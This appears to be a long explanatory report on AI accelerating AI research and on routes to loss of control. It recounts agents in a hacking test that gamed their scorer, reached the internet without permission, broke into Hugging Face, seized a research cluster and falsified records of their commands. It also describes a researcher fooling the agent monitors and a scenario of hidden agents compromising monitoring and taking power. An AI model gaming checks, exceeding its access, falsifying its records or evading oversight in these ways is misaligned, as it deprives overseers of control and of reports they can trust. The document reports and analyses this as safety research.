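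That would match the staff of the world's largest companies, but it is several thousand times smaller than the human population. The number is only illustrative, since an agent on a hard task can use far more tokens than this. To reach Karnofsky's population, developers would need many more chips or much more efficient models. They are working hard on both, and neither requires AI to do the research.

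METR looked for an early form of this danger in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

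The evidence about motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or make it look finished. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no case of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors agents. However, the monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and they could not read the researcher's notes. If they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, a conclusion that holds only while models have to do their difficult thinking in readable text.

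### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after the Frontier Risk Report, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. To see what the models could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

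Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They found that the shared server that supplied them with software also let them leave messages for other agents and reach the internet.

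| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for others on the shared server |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents brings the server down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
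| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face login details that users had exposed on the internet, and break into its systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own systems and gain administrator control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents are behind it |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests; it connects the activity to Hugging Face and goes public |

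The main attack on Hugging Face lasted two or three days, and the whole July episode lasted eleven days. Agents had been communicating without permission, on and off, for almost ten weeks, starting with the first message in May. They took a limited amount of private data and many login credentials from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says they did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

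The investigators also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn about the test's automated scorer in order to fool it. This corrected Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), written the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, which described a plot to steal the answers to the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task within about four hours, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

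The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients delegated parts of the work to others. Some agents ended their own runs early, at the risk of failing their task, so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records investigators examined, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command, although these were all small tests and easy to spot. The agents were mainly trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

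This evidence has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, examined only the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and the investigation did not cover its safeguards. But OpenAI's own account agrees on the main points, and a company would not want to invent such an account.

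An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, and OpenAI had trained it by familiar methods. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* notes that the model was not Astra. The attack did not require an AI system to build a better one. One doubt about Karnofsky's argument is whether separate copies would cooperate at all. In this incident they did, without anyone telling them to and in a setting that OpenAI had tried to isolate. The incident was otherwise far from his scenario, since it involved only about a thousand copies and they were trying to pass a test.

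### Losing influence without an attack

AI could also do lasting harm gradually, without misuse, rogue agents or any single disaster. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. A company gives some of its work to AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. Government offices do the same. People check the results at first, but checking is slow, and organizations save money by doing less of it. Over time, employers need fewer workers, and states depend less on their citizens' taxes and service. Institutions listen to people partly because they need them, so people lose influence. Eventually people may be unable to take back control of decisions, because they no longer know how to do the work and the institutions that could order the change also run on AI.

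Grey and Segerie describe several risks of widespread AI use, including power concentrating in a few hands and people losing skills they no longer practise. They stress that these risks "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". The risks depend on how widely people use AI and how much they leave to it, so they could grow considerably even with systems that are mediocre at AI research.

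There is less direct evidence for danger from people gradually handing decisions to AI than for danger from hacking. Anthropic's automated code reviewer is a small example of such a handover. Giving Claude that work is sensible on its own, and so is each similar decision that would follow. Societies can resist through voters who demand that people keep certain decisions and courts that insist on a human judge, but these methods work best while people still have bargaining power.

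### When people build it themselves

Companies have made their models more capable mostly by using more chips, more data and better methods that people devised. The same approach could produce a system that outwits the people in charge of it. For example, a company might train a larger model that gains many abilities at once, including some that nobody tested for. Training might also give the model aims that the company didn't intend. If the model is capable enough, people can't stop it from acting on those aims.

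Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they claim that if people build superhuman AI, they lose control by default. The claim applies equally if other AI systems build it. RSI is one way to reach superhuman AI, and possibly the fastest, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

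This may seem odd, because Yudkowsky did so much to make self-improvement famous. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger say that he did once think a program rewriting itself was the most likely path, but that this was not the main reason he emphasized self-improvement. Around 2008 he and his colleagues were arguing with people who also expected AI to change the world, but less abruptly, or with less of the power in a single system. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought that computing would keep improving at its usual pace even after AI could help with the research. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a superintelligence could outstrip the rest of humanity. Self-improvement helped explain why AI might quickly go far beyond the human level, so people who already accept that have less need of the argument.

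A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. The review argues that the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The Hugging Face incident is relevant to the last question. If weaker systems cause trouble that people survive and learn from, developers may be better prepared for a superhuman one than Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

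### Would a capable system want power?

Some researchers think that people who fear hostile AI confuse intelligence with ambition. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, quotes Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher, as saying that no machine will "wake up" one day and decide to enslave its creators. In reply, the collection accepts this but says that a powerful system could still kill people inadvertently, by using what they depend on for something else.

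Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares on similar grounds. It says they wrongly assume that any powerful system outside central control will pursue alien values, when complex systems can also correct themselves. It adds that a superintelligence would have to deal with markets and societies, which also predict and adapt.

The evidence from 2026 supports LeCun in part. METR found no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no wish to rule anyone. But those agents took control of other people's computers because control was useful for passing a test. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. An agent can do this without a drive for dominance if it has a goal, a reason to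 think that more access would help, and too little restraint.

So LeCun may be right about what machines want but too optimistic about what they will do. However, the access the agents took was small and temporary, and it doesn't show that a system would try to take over a country to improve a test score. His objection also doesn't apply to two of the routes, because a criminal who misuses a model supplies the bad intentions and gradual disempowerment doesn't require any.

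### Could people recover?

Someone who favours waiting could accept nearly all of this and still defend RSI as the threshold. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks, which harm a vast number of people but allow for eventual recovery, from existential risks, which humanity could never recover from. Someone could argue that AI might cause terrible damage before RSI, but that people would repair it and learn from it. After RSI, the damage could become permanent because AI might pull so far ahead that nobody could correct a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* supports part of this view. It describes a "point of no return", after which people who had lost control of AI could not regain it, and explains how self-improvement might bring AI to that point.

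This is a good reply, but waiting that long is very risky. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. A policy that takes effect only at the point of no return leaves people exposed to every lesser harm, including catastrophes of that size. The reply is also more convincing for some routes than for others.

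The argument that people could respond to harm from AI that can't yet improve itself is strongest for misuse, because most misuse would leave them able to do so. Software makers can patch flaws, and companies can rebuild their systems, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime already costs perhaps $500 billion a year, and the world economy keeps going. Grey and Segerie list even an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions, among the disasters that humanity would probably recover from. But a government could use AI to set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove, which they class as existential. And once thieves have copied a model's weights, its developer can't get every copy back.

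If human researchers build a superhuman system without AI's help, whether the threshold is met in time depends on how it is defined. As Good pointed out, a system that surpasses people at every kind of mental work can also do AI research. A threshold based on what the model can do, like OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent", would therefore be met at about the same time as the danger arrived, if not before. A threshold based on whether AI progress has sped up, or whether AI has built a successor, could be met too late, because the first superhuman system might escape control before it had improved anything. Humans are also becoming less likely to build such a system without AI's help. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, so whoever builds superhuman AI will probably have had a lot of help from AI.

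The reply doesn't apply well to gradual disempowerment. People could reverse any single decision to rely on AI, but there may come a time when they can't reverse all of them together. That time isn't tied to AI's skill at research, so it could come before RSI, if institutions adopt AI quickly, or long after it. A slow process does leave more time to notice and object, but someone watching only for RSI could miss the growing reliance on AI.

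The many-copies route is the hardest to judge. The Hugging Face incident was recoverable. OpenAI stopped the agents, locked away the weights of the model responsible and delayed other training. Cotra, one of the three investigators, is nevertheless alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating that agents did six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her personal impression rather than a measurement.

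Cotra thinks that AI agents could try hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company if the number of agents cooperating, their ambition and their skill at deception jumped by as much again. She expected them to be capable of this within about six months of August 2026. The agents could weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit the company's newer models, which would further hide and expand the deployment. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company and the development of its future models. By then governments and armies might also depend on those models, and the agents could seize power by force.

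AI takes over AI development fairly late in this sequence. The company may lose its chance to recover much earlier, when the hidden agents become too well protected for it to find and remove. People could still be designing the models at that stage. A supporter of waiting can answer that RSI would still give a warning, because the final seizure of power comes after AI has taken over the research. But the company would be looking for that warning with monitoring systems that the agents had already compromised.

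## Would anyone know that the line had been crossed?

Nobody can measure recursive self-improvement directly, so companies and outside researchers track indirect signs, such as how much code AI writes, how much faster staff believe they work, how models score on tests, and how long a task a model can finish alone. Estimates based on these signs differ widely on how much faster AI research has become. For Anthropic alone, they range from 1.1 times to 12 times.

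Anthropic is the best-documented case because in 2026 it let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. Even so, people who have read the results disagree about whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

### What the signs measure

Code is the easiest thing to count. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the amount of code but not its quality.

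AI's share of the code can also overstate its share of the work. If engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI makes that part instant, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, even though AI now writes all the code. But when code takes less time to write, people can try things they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output, and every economic model in the analysis showed output more than doubling from coding agents alone. As a simplified example of this kind of reasoning, suppose output depends one third on code and two thirds on everything else, so that it grows with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then doubles the output. However, Kwa assumes that each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, which Anthropic's warning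 puts in doubt, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Judgment about what to try next matters more for full automation. Anthropic compared the next step Claude proposed in a research project with the step a human researcher took. Claude's step was better in 64% of the cases that Anthropic had selected because the human had chosen weakly, but in only about 20% of the cases where the human had chosen well. If researchers choose weakly in one case out of four (an invented figure), Claude would do better in about 31% of all cases (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 20 = 31). Someone who saw only the 64% could misread it as showing that Claude already has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

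Companies can also ask their staff. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers gave median estimates that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. METR expected the figure for speed to be higher. Someone who finishes three reports in the time one used to take, for example, may find that the extra two weren't worth much. Asked the same question about different years, respondents said the tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

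People are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become better at judging how the tools affect their speed.

A large claimed gain can also be hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would have to mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each real hour, on everything from coding to meetings. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought a gain that large very unlikely. By October 2026, Anthropic staff who answered informal polls estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

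Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, don't depend on anyone's impressions. Their main weakness is that models eventually get nearly everything right, and after that a better model can't score noticeably higher. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less conviction, partly because models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests.

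METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is designed to avoid the ceiling by using tasks of very different lengths. It estimates the task length, measured in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. But the testers need to know how long each task takes an expert, which is easy to find out for a ten-minute task and hard for a three-week one. With only a few very long tasks available, a lucky success or an unfair scoring rule can shift the result a lot.

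In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from METR's tests of public models that the skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly while becoming harder to measure. The difficulty of measuring them makes it harder to know when a threshold has been crossed. To tell whether a model can do all of a researcher's job, testers need tasks about as hard as research itself, including some with no clear right answer. Existing tests work best well below that level.

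### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside measurement of AI research acceleration so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

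METR relied on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration factor would be 1.9. (The points are invented, but 1.9 is what METR found.)

| METR's estimate | Acceleration factor | What the figure reflects |
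|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | Other reasonable choices, such as how to assume difficulty varies between tasks |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | The same kind of analysis with other companies' models added |
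| Overall judgment | About 2 | Benchmarks together with evidence that METR could not publish |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 deserves more attention than the interval around 1.9. At 1.1, Anthropic's progress has barely sped up, while at 2.9 its pace has nearly tripled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's statement that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores therefore can't show which estimate is right. Most of the METR team judged that the true figure was around 2, but the team said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

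METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would also exaggerate the change. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump.

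All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that nobody knows how well it applies to messier work. This gap is serious because choosing research directions is messy work and AI has been slow to take it over.

Readers can't check METR's overall judgment, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could at least say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

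Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, gave much the same reason in public. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a fair concern. The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research will often describe how to do it, so a company has good reason to withhold that evidence even when it contains nothing embarrassing.

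METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how the company divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but dropped this part of the work midway. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

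METR thought AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this a guess with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the explanation. For late 2025, it thought other factors probably played a large part. The people doing the research also disagreed about the cause. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

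Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In the earlier example, where computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a year at double speed needs a combined 81-fold gain. If computing still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (81 / 3), which normally takes three years. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a figure of 2 to 3 times the normal rate.

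Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter about equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times as much labour, with a lot of uncertainty.

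This is close to the 12 times from the staff polls, which makes the polls look a little less far-fetched. But the agreement isn't strong evidence. Staff voted with emoji in a chat program, METR treated the result as very rough, and Cotra's figure would change a lot if her assumptions changed slightly.

One of those assumptions is that Anthropic did not also speed up its spending on computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did, because researchers who produce more ideas need more computing to test them. Tadepalli borrows a model from Greenblatt:

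software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI triples the effective labour and the company triples its research computing to match, progress triples. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8, so it would have produced roughly 40% of the increase. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below 50% once the extra computing is counted.

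METR's finding about the computing used for training doesn't obviously answer Tadepalli, who is talking about the computing used to test ideas. But Tadepalli's case starts from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, while METR saw data that the public has not seen. It is also unclear what "due to AI" should mean. If AI made the researchers so productive that buying more computing became worthwhile, then AI also helped cause the part of the acceleration that came from the extra computing.

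### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

The dispute began with the February 2026 report in which Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published, including its own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

In May METR criticised the survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because evidence from after the model's release suggested that it could not automate research in any important field. But a company that looks only for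 a model able to replace its researchers could miss the point at which its existing researchers start working several times faster.

Anthropic addressed acceleration directly in its next report, in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

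METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR said that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That seems right, because although both descriptions are accurate, someone who heard "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably think the company was some distance from its threshold.

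In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

That same week, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in a stock-market filing quoted by Cotra that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast, which seemed to meet both parts of the test. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

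Nobody in this dispute denies that AI has made Anthropic's research considerably faster. They disagree about whether a figure close to 2 counts as 2, and about which baseline to use. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold is the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. A factor of 1.9 overstates the speedup over Anthropic's best earlier rate if that period was unusually slow, and understates it if AI was already helping a good deal by 2025. Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, but the threshold has not been based on that comparison since the July revision.

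The threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects, which favours Cotra's reading. But companies use filings to warn investors about many things that may never happen, so "may imminently meet" is weaker than a forecast. Tadepalli's objection concerns the other part of the test, the cause of the doubling. In Cotra's summary, the doubling must be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs. The case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is therefore weaker if more of the acceleration comes from extra research computing.

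The published evidence makes Cotra's conclusion plausible but does not establish it. The low end of METR's interval, 1.5, is about 79% of the central estimate. If future estimates were equally uncertain, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval lay above 2. Waiting for that much certainty would in effect set a higher threshold than the one in Anthropic's policy.

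### Why outsiders find out late

AI companies usually use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this hid most of the acceleration. Once the internal models are included, Anthropic's progress can't be explained as one jump with Mythos and otherwise its old pace, though someone could reasonably have concluded that from the public models alone.

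Even well-informed people underestimated the change. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic's published estimates rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 times in one model's documentation to about 1.7 times in another's. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's figure and thinks others should have paid more attention to warnings from people inside the companies.

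Outside evaluators see internal models only if the company lets them. METR had far better access to Anthropic than usual in the autumn, but it worked from records and interviews and did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models. METR (2026) had worked on ordinary terms earlier, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had ten business days to test the model and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

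Anthropic had even more power over a review of another part of its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that the company could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced a new approach to independent evaluators.

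None of this suggests that METR softened its findings. It told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But an evaluator that has to be invited back is in a weak position, because the company can shorten the next visit without giving a reason. The company also controls what the evaluator can compare. If Anthropic had refused to share the scores of its unreleased models, METR could have followed the same method and found much less acceleration.

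Some people outside the company have more authority to investigate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so and should at least do so next time. After METR's assessment came out, Mowshowitz also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence without handing it to competitors, but they would need people who could interpret it.

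Anthropic faces this dispute largely because it gave METR access. A company that shared nothing might be further along, and outsiders would have no figure to dispute. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

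### Can a fixed line stay in the right place?

AI researchers expected much of this secrecy. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that were best at coding and research for their own use. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty-five people are too few to represent the whole field, but many of them worked on the systems in question.

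Opinions were split over whether regulators should set red lines. One objection was that regulators can't measure whether people are losing control of AI development, so they base the red line on something measurable that seems to go along with it. As the technology changes, the red line tends to become a poorer indicator of that risk.

The share of code written by AI can be a misleading sign that the line has been crossed. AI now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but people still choose most of what the company works on. In 2023, a rule that laboratories must stop at 80% might have looked like a sensible way to prevent runaway self-improvement. Enforcing it would have stopped Anthropic too early for that purpose, while quietly dropping it would have shown developers that red lines can move. The rule could also fail to stop a laboratory that kept people typing a fifth of the code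 while AI took over every decision that mattered.

Anthropic's doubling test tracks the danger more closely because it concerns the speed of progress itself. But it depends on an index, a starting date and a judgment about causes, and reasonable people have already disagreed about all three. A simpler number would be easier to enforce but would become outdated sooner. A broad standard such as "dramatic acceleration" would stay useful longer but leave the decision to whoever has the data, currently the company.

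Almost all participants favoured more transparency, whatever they thought of red lines. Transparency doesn't require everyone to agree in advance on the right number, and outsiders who could see the internal trends could notice a change that no existing rule describes. But those trends were among the things Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

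## How fast would AI progress after the line?

Once AI systems do most of the research, better systems do more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last, which slows progress down. How much time people have to respond depends largely on which effect is stronger.

I. J. Good thought that the first machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a machine might not, because good ideas could become too hard to find, or a shortage of something AI can't supply could hold back progress.

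### A simple model of the loop

Their starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces new technology. "Software" here means the methods and code that a developer uses to train and run models. If software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can reach the same capability with half the computing. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. The loop then works like this:

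1. AI researchers double the efficiency of the software.
2. The same chips can now do about twice as much research, by running more copies of the AI or better ones.
3. The next doubling takes more work, because the easier ideas are gone.
4. If the work has grown by less than a factor of two, the next doubling takes less time than the last one. If it has grown by more, the next doubling takes longer.

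The returns parameter, *r*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, with twice as much research labour to do it:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without any more chips or people, and when it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

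For example, suppose the first doubling takes 6 months.

| Each later doubling takes | *r* | Four doublings (16-fold) | Eight doublings (256-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | About 1.5 | 17.7 months | 25 months |
| As long as the last | 1 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | About 0.8 | 32.2 months | 99 months |

The difference is noticeable over four doublings and much larger over eight. When each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the second group of four takes only about 7 months, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 30 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real system can do that, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and people's safety depends on how capable AI becomes before then.

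The starting speed can matter as much as *r*. Handing research over to AI could cause a one-off jump in pace, because AI systems work quickly and around the clock. If the jump cut the first doubling from 6 months to 1 month, and each later doubling took 1.2 times as long as the one before, four doublings would take only 5.4 months. Even though progress would be slowing down, people would have much less time to react than in the accelerating example.

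### Estimates of *r*

Nobody knows whether *r* is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reported estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. They also warned that the available measures of research effort and of the resulting improvements are very imperfect.

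The best-known forecast from this kind of model comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. In the formula above, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last when *r* is 1.2, 2.8 times as long when it is 0.4, and 0.6 times as long when it is 3.6. Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that more than ten years would fit into one.

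A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to the forecast's estimate of the effect of automating AI research were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that people would mistake a formal presentation for evidence. That is reasonable, since a range from 0.4 to 3.6 rules out very little. The forecast is more useful for showing that a very fast rise is possible than for estimating how likely it is.

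Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself, with people still doing part of the research. They put *r* at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. They then asked how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used at Anthropic. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or increase it by about 15% per point.

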